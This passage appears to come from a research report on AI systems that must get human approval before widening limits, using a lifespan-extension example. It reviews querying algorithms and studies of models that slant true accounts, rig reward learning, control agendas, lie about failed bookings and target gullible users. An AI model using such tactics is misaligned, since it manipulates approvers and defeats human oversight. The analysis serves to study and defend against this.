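The AI has to estimate these probabilities, and its estimates could be badly wrong. But a wrong estimate only wastes a question, since the AI still can't act until somebody says yes. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts in their algorithm. A rough method of choosing questions makes the agent less useful, but the agent stays safe because its final plan still has to satisfy the linear program. I think this is the best feature of the approach.

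They also ran a version with probabilities, in which the minimax-regret question beat the greedy one except when approval was very unlikely or almost certain. They didn't report a comparison with a method that maximizes the expected gain, so the result doesn't settle which criterion is better.

The AI can also use expected gains to decide when to stop asking. Suppose each question imposes a loss of 1 on people. The AI should ask about B, which has an expected gain of 4.5. If people approve, a second question about A would add only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average, and if they refuse, it would add 0.4. Both are less than 1, so the AI should stop after the first question. The loss is hard to quantify because it includes the approvers' time and the careless answers they may give once they are tired.

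### When every plan needs permission

An AI with the task of ending ageing starts with no permitted plan that would succeed, because any success would break the bound on lifespan. It could do nothing, which would be safe but useless. Zhang and colleagues rule that out in the 2020 paper by requiring the agent to reach its goal. The agent asks about one feature at a time and has an estimate of how likely each approval is. It tries to find either a permitted plan or proof that none exists, in as few questions as possible.

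The paper's smallest example applies well to ageing. Suppose a treatment requires raising the upper bound on lifespan, which people would approve with probability 0.5. It also requires either raising the upper bound on population or reducing the lower bound on births, and people would approve each of those with probability 0.6.

A natural approach is to take the plan most likely to get through and begin with its likeliest approval, in this case population. But the AI can't stop after that question, whatever the answer. If people approve the population bound, it still has to ask about lifespan. If they refuse, it has to ask about births, and then about lifespan if they approve births. The average number of questions is

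0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24

If the AI asks about lifespan first, then half the time people refuse and the matter is closed. Otherwise it asks about population, and about births only if people refuse population. The average is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

To find good orders in general, the AI keeps two lists. The first contains the set of bounds that each plan needs, which here are {lifespan, population} and {lifespan, births}. Once every set on this list contains a refusal, no plan is left. The second contains the *irreducible infeasible sets*, a term from linear programming. If people refuse every bound in one of these sets, no plan is possible, but if they approve any one of those bounds and everything outside the set, some plan is. For ageing, these sets are {lifespan} and {population, births}. Once every set on this list contains an approval, the AI has a permitted plan.

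The agent therefore faces two *set-cover* problems, in which it must pick at least one item from every set on a list, using as few items as possible. Refusals cover the list of plans and approvals cover the list of blocking sets. The agent can choose the question but not the answer, so it looks for a question that will make good progress on one list or the other. The simpler of the paper's two scoring rules multiplies the chance of approval by the share of blocking sets an approval would cover, multiplies the chance of refusal by the share of plans a refusal would end, and adds the results. Lifespan scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Population and births each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5.

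Starting with the bound that every plan needs is not always best. Suppose people are very likely to accept longer lives (0.9) but very unlikely to accept either a larger population or fewer births (0.1 each). The simple rule still starts with lifespan and takes 2.71 questions on average. The paper's other rule, which estimates how many questions would remain under each outcome, starts with population and then births, and averages 2.09. People will probably refuse both, and without either way of making room, there is no point in holding a public debate about living to 150.

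When the agent runs out of possible plans, it stops and reports that "no safe policy exists". This is useful to know, and an honest system should be willing to report it. But it means only that people have refused something in every plan the agent could find, and a better treatment might need different bounds.

The paper appears to compute the blocking sets incorrectly. It looks for sets that share exactly one bound with every plan, which works for ageing. But suppose there are three bounds and each pair is enough for some plan. Every irreducible blocking set then contains two bounds, and one of the plans needs both of them, so the search finds nothing. The algorithm takes an empty list to mean that a permitted plan exists, so it would stop asking too early. This could easily happen with linked variables, though it would harm no one because the linear program would then fail to produce a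 plan. Looking for sets that share *at least* one bound with every plan, and discarding any that contain a smaller such set, would fix this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two scoring rules on 6-by-6 grids with five random walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both rules needed only slightly more questions than the best possible strategy, and the rule that needs more computation came a little closer. With 14 carpets, finding the best possible next question took about 41 seconds, and the scoring rules were much faster. Among simpler methods, one that only pursued approvals did well only when approvals were likely, and one that only tried to prove the task impossible did well only when they were rare. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, where the algorithm had five seconds to build its lists, the rule that needs more computation still came closest to an oracle that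 knew every answer in advance.

Computers generated all the answers in these experiments. No person had to decide anything about a carpet.

### What the algorithms take for granted

Both papers assume that somebody has already listed the features and that the user understands them. If nobody has listed the age of people in power, the AI will neither protect it nor ask about it.

They also assume that the agent has a complete model of the world. To see that the population bound is relevant, the AI must already know that its treatment will make the population grow. An AI that gets this wrong will not ask about the bound and will break it by accident.

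Features in these worlds change only when the robot changes them, so the choice of baseline doesn't matter. In a world that changes on its own, the rule would amount to a starting-state baseline, and the agent would again take sushi off the conveyor belt.

Another assumption is that there is one user, who has a fixed opinion about every feature and reports it truthfully. That's reasonable for a carpet, but most people have no settled opinion on whether the human lifespan should be 150 years. They may form one only when somebody asks, and whoever asks may influence it.

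Finally, the answer about one feature is supposed to reveal nothing about the others, but the ageing example doesn't fit this assumption. A sensible person asked whether lifespan may rise to 150 would want to know what happens to births. Someone who would refuse a larger population in isolation might accept it in exchange for the treatment, but the algorithm would already have recorded a refusal and moved on.

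One answer is for the AI to ask about whole plans, first proposing longer lives with a larger population and then, if people refused, longer lives with fewer births. If people judged each part separately, as the example assumes, they would approve the first plan with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the average number of questions would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. That is no more questions than the best order for single bounds requires, and people can see what they are agreeing to.

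The 2018 paper allows for permissions that are more complicated than yes or no. A user might let the robot move boxes a short distance, or leave inside doors open as long as the outside doors are shut. Zhang and colleagues tried one such case, in which some doors only had to be closed again by the end. When allowed two questions, the greedy method asked whether a door was locked and whether that same door needed closing, while their own algorithm asked about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so there was little to gain from permission to leave it open.

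These finer permissions make planning much harder. The agent has to consider every relevant combination of values, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as states of the world. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying cautiously, for instance by closing every door even if some could stay open. If the designers can guarantee that all the boxes have the same status, the robot can ask about one box and apply the answer to the rest.

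Bound queries, which Regan and Boutilier used for rewards, are another possible approach for a single number such as a bound on lifespan. Each question splits the remaining interval in half. Finding the highest acceptable lifespan between 120 and 1,000 years to within ten years would take seven questions. The method only works if everyone who accepts 300 years also accepts 200, and it leaves out everything else a grant has to specify.

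### Learning from feedback instead

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) object in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that the Michigan algorithms are no use when every plan does some damage. The robot gives up, even though its owner might have preferred a slightly dirty rug to an undelivered box. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, predicts the penalty for situations it hasn't asked about, and keeps the total penalty low while accepting a limited loss on its main task.

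One study tested several kinds of feedback in two simulated settings: a robot pushing a box near a rug, and a car driving through puddles near pedestrians. Asking a simulated user to approve or reject randomly chosen actions reduced the damage considerably after 500 answers. Corrections worked with fewer examples, but somebody had to watch the robot the whole time. Demonstrations were less reliable because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator never went.

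Where some damage was unavoidable, strict approval did worse because the simulated user rejected every harmful action, so the robot couldn't tell mild harm from severe harm. Any approval system that collects only yes or no has this weakness. The method also did worse when Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor type from what the robot could observe. The robot then received conflicting answers about situations that looked identical to it, and more feedback couldn't fix that.

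This approach gives up the rule that unknown means locked, since the agent does things nobody has approved because they resemble things somebody did approve. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit it to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, which seems right and excludes changes to the human lifespan. But the same kind of prediction could still supply the approval probabilities that the 2020 algorithm needs, where a mistake would only waste a question. It could also help the agent choose what form a question should take. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that chooses where to ask and what kind of feedback to ask for, weighing what it would learn against the burden on the user.

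An agent can also ask for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, without needing a list of unknown features. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that this can work even when some mistakes are permanent. When asked, a mentor shows their agent what the mentor would do. The agent asks unless its current state is close enough to an earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is now considering. Under fairly standard assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks less often over time.

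The questions can become rarer very slowly. In the proof, the number of questions over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving constants aside, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. For ageing, it would also be hard to find a mentor, because a world full of 150-year-olds would be as unfamiliar to any human as it was to the AI.

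### How well current agents ask

AI agents built on language models have mostly asked too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests of this. In one, ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and even less often as conversations went on. In another, agents made up missing details when they should have asked for them.

Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to do so either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be of use. The researchers got better results by training a model. They rewarded it for a question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, and separately for asking only when the request was ambiguous. The trained model beat the strongest competing method on three sets of question-answering tasks.

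Training a model only on what it must not do seems less effective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents to avoid unwanted actions, then gave them tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask.

Most of this work is about missing information, not approval. The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. Under this rule, an AI that was quite certain its user wants to live to 150 would have no reason to ask, even if it lacked permission to make that possible. The training method of Li and colleagues also needs a correct answer to compare with, and none is available for how long a human life should be.

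*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) instead ties the decision to possible harm, with three levels of response. When the potential regret is low, the system carries on and keeps a log. At a medium level it may slow down or notify a person without waiting for a reply, and at a high level it interrupts its work or hands the decision to a human. Widening a bound would always require the high-level response, because an unanswered notice isn't an approval.

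Users may want to be asked about different bounds than designers expect. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they didn't want more control over the task the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes than over the low-stakes tasks. They seemed to want more control when an action was irreversible or visible to outsiders, though the study couldn't separate the two effects. If that holds more widely, people will want to be asked about a permanent injection more than about a yearly dose, even if both lead to the same lifespan.

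As people hand more work to agents, questions will also have to wait in line. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person who can answer one question at a time. An agent can search existing records for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. They also show that no method that ranks questions by considering one agent at a time is optimal, since the cost of a question depends on what else is waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

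Searching the records is a good way to spare people's attention when the question is which time zone to use in a report, but it can't produce an approval that nobody has given. If only the person can settle each question, the guarantee in Wang and colleagues is weaker, and the effort required could be up to twice the minimum.

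## Incentives to influence the approver

An AI that has chosen a bound to ask about must also tell people what they are deciding. Suppose its objective gives it 10 if the upper bound on lifespan moves to 150 years and 1 if it doesn't. The AI can describe its treatment in two ways. A balanced account covers the benefits, the serious illness that strikes one patient in fifty and the larger population that would follow. People who read it approve 30% of the time. A slanted account contains only true statements, but it omits the illness and puts population in an appendix. People who read that one approve 70% of the time. The expected scores are

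balanced: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

slanted: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3

An AI that maximizes its objective therefore sends the slanted account, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. The approver's answer affects its score, so it tries to get the answer that scores best.

Each extra percentage point of approval is worth 0.09 to this AI, because the two outcomes are 9 apart. The 40-point difference between the accounts is worth 3.6, and the AI would give up to that much elsewhere to gain it. Fines can offset the gain, but they have to be large. If reviewers catch one slanted account in ten, the fine must exceed 36 before the balanced account is the better choice for the AI.

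The AI also has the most to gain from influencing people who would refuse if they knew the facts. Persuasion can add at most 0.45 to the AI's score if people would approve 95% of the time after a balanced account, but up to 8.55 if they would approve 5% of the time. Influence does the most harm when people would otherwise refuse, because their refusals are the main reason for requiring approval.

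Approval is *influenceable* if the AI's actions can change the outcome other than by giving accurate information. For example, the AI might affect the outcome through how it words proposals, which proposals it makes and in what order, or changes to who is entitled to approve them.

### Learning an answer and choosing one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective from people while already pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker objective yields a reward of 10 and the doctor objective yields 1.

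If both parents would give the same answer, the child can only discover a fact that was there all along. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. In symbols,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*)

where *R* is an objective, *h* is the complete history of what the agent did and saw, and the sum covers every possible world *μ*. The history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

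Now suppose the mother would say banker, the father would say doctor, and the child, knowing this, asks the mother. This process is *riggable*, because the agent's own choices change the objective it can expect to end up with. In an *unriggable* process, that expectation is the same whatever the agent does. Approval of a bound fits the framework if the answer selects between an objective that permits lives of 150 years and one that forbids them. The process in the lifespan example is riggable, since the AI's choice of account raises the chance of the permissive objective from 30% to 70%.

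An AI can still abuse some unriggable processes. Suppose the treatment is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and people would approve only a safe one. If an AI swapped the yes and no boxes on the ballot, the chance of approval would stay at 50%, but people would approve exactly the treatments they meant to refuse. The AI gains from the swap if the dangerous treatment scores better. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that reverses the result of a coin toss so that it earns its reward by losing at chess. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would miss both manipulations.

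They proved that an agent that maximizes its expected score never picks a plan that is certain to be worse by every objective it might learn if the process is unriggable, but it may do so if the process is riggable. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both objectives, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 the child would get by asking the father. An AI could likewise pay for a publicity campaign that supporters and opponents of longer lives both consider a waste. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that relabelling the objectives can produce this kind of waste in any riggable process, and that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected objective as some uninfluenceable one.

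In one experiment, an agent on a small grid could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have told it to become a doctor, the agent avoided them and took the money. It valued that plan at 4.9 while its objective was still undecided, but the plan was worth −0.1 under the correct objective. Range preservation blocks this strategy by keeping a range locked when approval is unknown, so an AI gains nothing by avoiding the question.

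When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have earned by going directly. Armstrong and colleagues count this as a fault, since the agent already knew the answer. It would be a virtue in an AI that needs human approval, because being confident that a person will approve isn't the same as having their permission.

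Approval therefore can't be only a way of learning a fact. People have to be able to make decisions that no one predicted. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Why the incentive is hard to design away

Everitt and colleagues developed a way to find such incentives using a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from the agent's decision to whatever it affects and finally to the agent's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates and builds on this method. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could change its score by setting that variable separately from everything else. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the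 variable to the score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects these incentives to intention, since an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome helps it get utility.

When an AI asks for approval, its account of the treatment affects what the approvers believe and therefore how they answer. Their answer affects which plans are permitted, and so the AI's score. Designers could remove the link between the answer and the permitted plans, but then approval would have no effect. They could remove the link between the account and the approvers' beliefs, but then the approvers would learn nothing from the system that knows most about the treatment. The remaining option is to keep both links and change how the AI calculates its score.

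Choosing the score is even harder if the AI can change what people want as well as what they believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of judging outcomes depends on a changing state of mind. It measures the AI's influence on that state by comparing the state with what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

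In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets a higher total by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a simple class of problems in which the AI can change a person's values only once, and the change is permanent. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best the AI could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

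With lifespan, the time scale is decades. Someone might think it wrong for people to live to 150, accept a life-extending treatment after a long campaign, and be glad of it when she is 140. The table shows how six of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared would apply to her case.

| Whose values score the plan | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
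| Hers at the end | Any method is fine if she ends up content |
| Hers at the start | Her early views become fixed, even if she would have outgrown them |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Somebody must estimate them, and the AI can't help her improve on them |
| Hers at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often the AI can do almost nothing |
| Every set of values she might come to hold, all of which must prefer the plan to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

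None of the eight avoided undesirable influence while leaving the AI generally useful. Asking people after ten years whether they are happy with a wider bound is close to scoring the AI by the values they hold at the end. It can reveal unexpected harm, but it also gives the AI a reason to spend those ten years changing people's minds.

### Making the AI indifferent to the answer

Designers can remove the gap between 10 and 1 by giving the AI an extra 9 whenever people refuse. The AI then expects 10 whichever account it gives, so it gains nothing from the slanted one.

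*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that hands out permissions. At a concert, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and it later earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, the robot can judge who is an adult with two-thirds accuracy, and a human checks 1% of guests and penalizes mistakes. The robot's best strategy is to give everybody a wristband, which earns an average reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly.

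Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction that cancels what the robot would gain from later sales. The robot then gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. The 1% check didn't deter it before, but once the profit is gone, even a small penalty is enough.

An AI that asks for approval would need a similar small reason to be accurate, because indifference alone causes serious problems. If the AI earns 10 whatever happens, it has no reason to send a balanced account, or any account at all if writing one takes effort. It also has no reason to report someone else tampering with the vote. Indifference removes a useful incentive too, since wanting approval gives an AI a reason to look for a treatment that makes fewer people ill.

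The compensation must also be exact. If the AI gets 10 for a refusal when the exact compensation is 9, it does better when people refuse and has a reason to frighten them. The AI also has no reason to keep the arrangement in place, since an agent that deleted its correction would neither gain nor lose, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), designers can always make an agent indifferent, in the extreme case by deleting its whole objective. The difficulty is making the agent indifferent while keeping it useful.

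Spot checks can also determine an AI's entire reward instead of only adding a penalty. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that if the robot is rewarded only for the guests whom humans check, it acts as if every guest will be checked and gives wristbands only to those it believes are adults. A designer could do the same with requests for approval by sending a random few to thorough independent reviewers and scoring the AI on those alone. This works only if the AI can't influence which requests are reviewed and the reviewers can recognize a slanted account. It also suits small, frequent requests better than a decision about lifespan that may come up once in a generation.

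### Scoring by the answer people would have given

Another approach gives the AI credit for approval only to the extent that people would have approved without its influence. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an AI that must pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if it instead had to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on. In the lifespan example, the AI would score 3.7 with either account, because the 30% comes from the reference case and not from what people do after reading the account.

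Path-specific objectives are a more general version of this approach. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed them, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what anyone wants from it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. People's beliefs are an example. The agent plans as if the delicate part would develop as it does under some default behavior, so it doesn't count any benefit from changing that part.

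In one test, an agent wants an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for another reason, it takes the short way. This is unkind to the person, but the same behavior is good when applied to approvals, because the AI uses a permission that people have granted and has no incentive to make them grant it.

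The method doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on a simulated recommendation system in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method only slowed the drift in users' tastes, though it did so without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The agents are safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning it can withstand actions that aren't aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, but that opinions about living to 150, which most people have never had to form, are probably less so.

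All these methods need an estimate of an answer that nobody gave. For a new treatment, the reference answer is itself unclear, because without the AI people would never have heard of the treatment. The most workable reference is probably the answer people would give after reading an independent account of the treatment. The AI then still has a reason to improve the treatment: if a safer version would raise approval after the independent account from 30% to 60%, the AI's score rises from 3.7 to 6.4. But the AI also has a reason to look for a version whose harms the independent reviewers won't find.

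If many people are voting, the organizers can measure the reference answer by giving the AI's account to some randomly chosen voters and the independent account to others. With 50 people in each group, a difference between 30% and 70% approval would be obvious, but reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 35% would take roughly 1,400 in each group. A committee of twelve is too small to split this way.

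A predicted answer can't replace the real one either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that scoring by a hypothetical policy isn't useful if humans are meant to have actual control. The AI would have to wait for real approval before acting, and the prediction would determine only how much credit it got.

### A separate system to inform people

Designers could also have one system propose the change and another explain it. The proposing system still has 9 points at stake, but it no longer writes the explanation. The explaining system gets the same score whichever way people vote.

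Many human institutions handle the problem this way, and separating the two systems has similar weaknesses. The informing system depends on the proposing system for its facts, because the proposing system designed the treatment and ran the trials. A trial that stops before the illness appears will mislead even an honest informing system. Separation therefore works only if the informing system can see the raw data and order its own tests. If the two systems are copies of one model, they may also share faults.

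An informer with no stake in the answer needs some other reason to do its job. Designers could reward it for how well readers later answer factual questions about the treatment. This is better than rewarding it for approval, but it gives the informer a reason to teach only what the questions cover.

### Informing and manipulating

The most direct remedy is to forbid the AI to influence people. Carroll and colleagues tested a strict form of this rule, under which people's values must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing. A rule that also protected beliefs would be even stricter. It would forbid the AI to tell someone that one patient in fifty falls seriously ill, even though that fact should influence them.

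The theory of rigging doesn't separate good influence from bad either. Suppose the chance of approval is 30% if people hear nothing from the AI and 60% if they hear the plain truth. The AI's decision to speak changes the expected answer, so the process is riggable, although nobody would complain about the AI telling the truth. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about Bob. With the same numbers, the influence on him would look desirable if, for example, he learned something valuable instead of coming to believe in conspiracies.

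Requiring an AI to be truthful is necessary but not sufficient to prevent manipulation, since every sentence of the slanted account was true. Requiring full disclosure would fix the omission, but an AI could disclose everything in ten thousand pages that nobody finishes. Asking people afterwards whether they feel manipulated won't reveal manipulation that succeeded.

A more promising test is whether an account helps people tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose people with no account approve 30% of safe treatments and 30% of dangerous ones. If an account leads them to approve 60% of the safe treatments and 10% of the dangerous ones, it has informed them. If it leads them to approve 70% of both, it has only made them more willing to say yes. Researchers could run this test with volunteers and invented treatments, and could train an AI on the difference between the two approval rates instead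 of on approval. But somebody has to decide which treatments are safe enough to count as good, which is easy for a treatment that kills everyone who takes it and much harder for one that offers thirty more years of life but makes one patient in fifty ill.

Another test is whether people would object if they knew how the AI had chosen its words. Many would object if it had tried forty versions on people like them and used the one that got the most approvals, but few would mind if it had put the main risks first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models of changing values could let people express preferences about the changes themselves, which would give this test a formal basis. Enforcing the test would require records of how the AI wrote the account.

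### Models that learned to please susceptible users

A theoretical incentive matters only if real systems respond to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to get approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on those ratings.

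Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a tool for booking tickets failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted encouragement. Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when as few as 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior only with them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. This is worrying for approvals because a few people often decide a close vote, and 2% of a 650-member parliament is 13 votes.

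The attempted fixes only partly worked. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of it, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started steering users away from making one, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Someone who checks an AI's reasoning for attempts to manipulate its approvers may therefore find only what looks like sincere concern for them.

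These were small models from 2024, and every user was simulated. The chatbots could also learn from thousands of ratings, while a formal vote on lifespan might happen once. But agents already make many small requests for permission. The chatbots' learned habits carried over to similar tasks and often to quite different ones, so designers who train an agent on whether people approve its small requests have reason to worry about how it will make large ones.

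### Persuasion of real people

By 2026, researchers had much better evidence about how well AI can persuade actual humans. In June, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the largest comparison with expert persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants whom the persuaders tried to convince.

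In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The first conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a group that chatted about something unrelated, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, they moved opinion by 9.7 points.

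Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. For a rough comparison with the lifespan example, suppose 30% of voters support a bound at first, 48% of the others change their minds and no supporter does. Approval then rises to about 64%, so the 70% in the example may be high but isn't absurd.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

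The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. So if people approve a wider bound because of a conversation with the AI, we can't rely on them to have rejected its false statements.

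A limit on length and speed is attractive because people can enforce it without having to distinguish informing from manipulating. But participants who talked to the slower AI rated both its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. The limit also makes less sense for a written dossier, which approvers can read at their own pace and hand to experts.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation about the charity Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7, so the effect extends beyond stated opinions to giving away money.

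The researchers told the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure its ability to persuade, not its inclination to. Participants also talked to only one persuader, with no opponent to answer it, no colleagues to consult and no staff to check its claims. A legislature or regulator has all of these safeguards, at least in principle, but the experiments don't show how much they help. The safeguards could also fail if the staff rely on the same AI for their briefings.

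A delay before the vote may be a better protection. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the persuasion experiments on policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations about charity also had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later. A long delay between the AI's account and the vote would therefore remove most of this kind of influence, though people would probably forget much of the accurate information too. The delay would have to apply to every conversation with the AI, because an approver who talked to it again the night before the vote would be exposed to the same influence again.

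## Who drafts the proposal, and approval by small steps

A delay before the vote gives the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade, but people can still vote only on what is on the ballot. If the AI writes the ballot, it can steer the result without saying anything false or slanted, just by choosing which bound to propose and when.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer gains from the power to draft the proposal when voters can only accept or reject a single offer. Their proposer was a public agency that wanted the largest budget it could get. If voters rejected the offer, spending went to a *reversion point* that the law fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

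Suppose the upper bound on life expectancy is 85 years and a voter's ideal is 100. Only distance from 100 matters to her, so she is as unhappy with 115 as with 85. An AI that wants the highest possible bound proposes 115, or a shade less, and she accepts. She would much rather have had 100, but nobody offered it. The highest bound she will accept is

2 × ideal − reversion point

If the reversion point is 95, the AI gets only 105. If it is 100 or more, she refuses every increase.

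Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters may be better off if an agency can raise some money without asking them, because refusing its proposal then does them less harm. Similarly, a law that let the AI move the bound to 95 without approval would lower the final bound from 115 to 105, five years from the voter's ideal instead of fifteen.

Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve one that every one of them thinks is too expensive. The proposer doesn't need to be cynical. They had in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe their service deserves more money. An AI that sincerely valued longer lives would also propose 115.

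The model also gives a reason to doubt permissions that expire unless people renew them. Romer and Rosenthal warned that if budgets fell to zero without renewal by legislators, agencies with popular programs would gain power, because nobody would dare let those programs lapse. Likewise, a patient who needs a yearly dose to stay alive would accept almost any terms for renewal, which is another reason for expiry to stop only new treatments.

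### When the ideal moves with the bound

The 1978 model covers a single vote and a voter whose ideal does not change. If people instead always want ten years more than the current bound, then at 85 their ideal is 95, and they accept anything up to 105. At 105 their ideal is 115, and they accept up to 125. In the third vote they accept 145. They would have refused 145 at the start, because it was 50 years from their ideal and the existing bound was only 10 years from it.

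Small steps work here only because people's ideal moves. If it had stayed at 95, the bound would have stopped at 105. Smaller steps would then have left the AI worse off, because after a move from 85 to 95 people would have had exactly what they wanted and refused any further change.

People might also adapt only partly. If each ten years added to the bound raises their ideal by eight, successive votes take the bound to 105, 117 and about 124, and it approaches 135 but never passes it. If each ten years added raises their ideal by five or less, only the first vote succeeds. How far a series of small approvals can go therefore depends on how completely people adapt, and nobody appears to have measured that for lifespan.

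### Learning or manipulation

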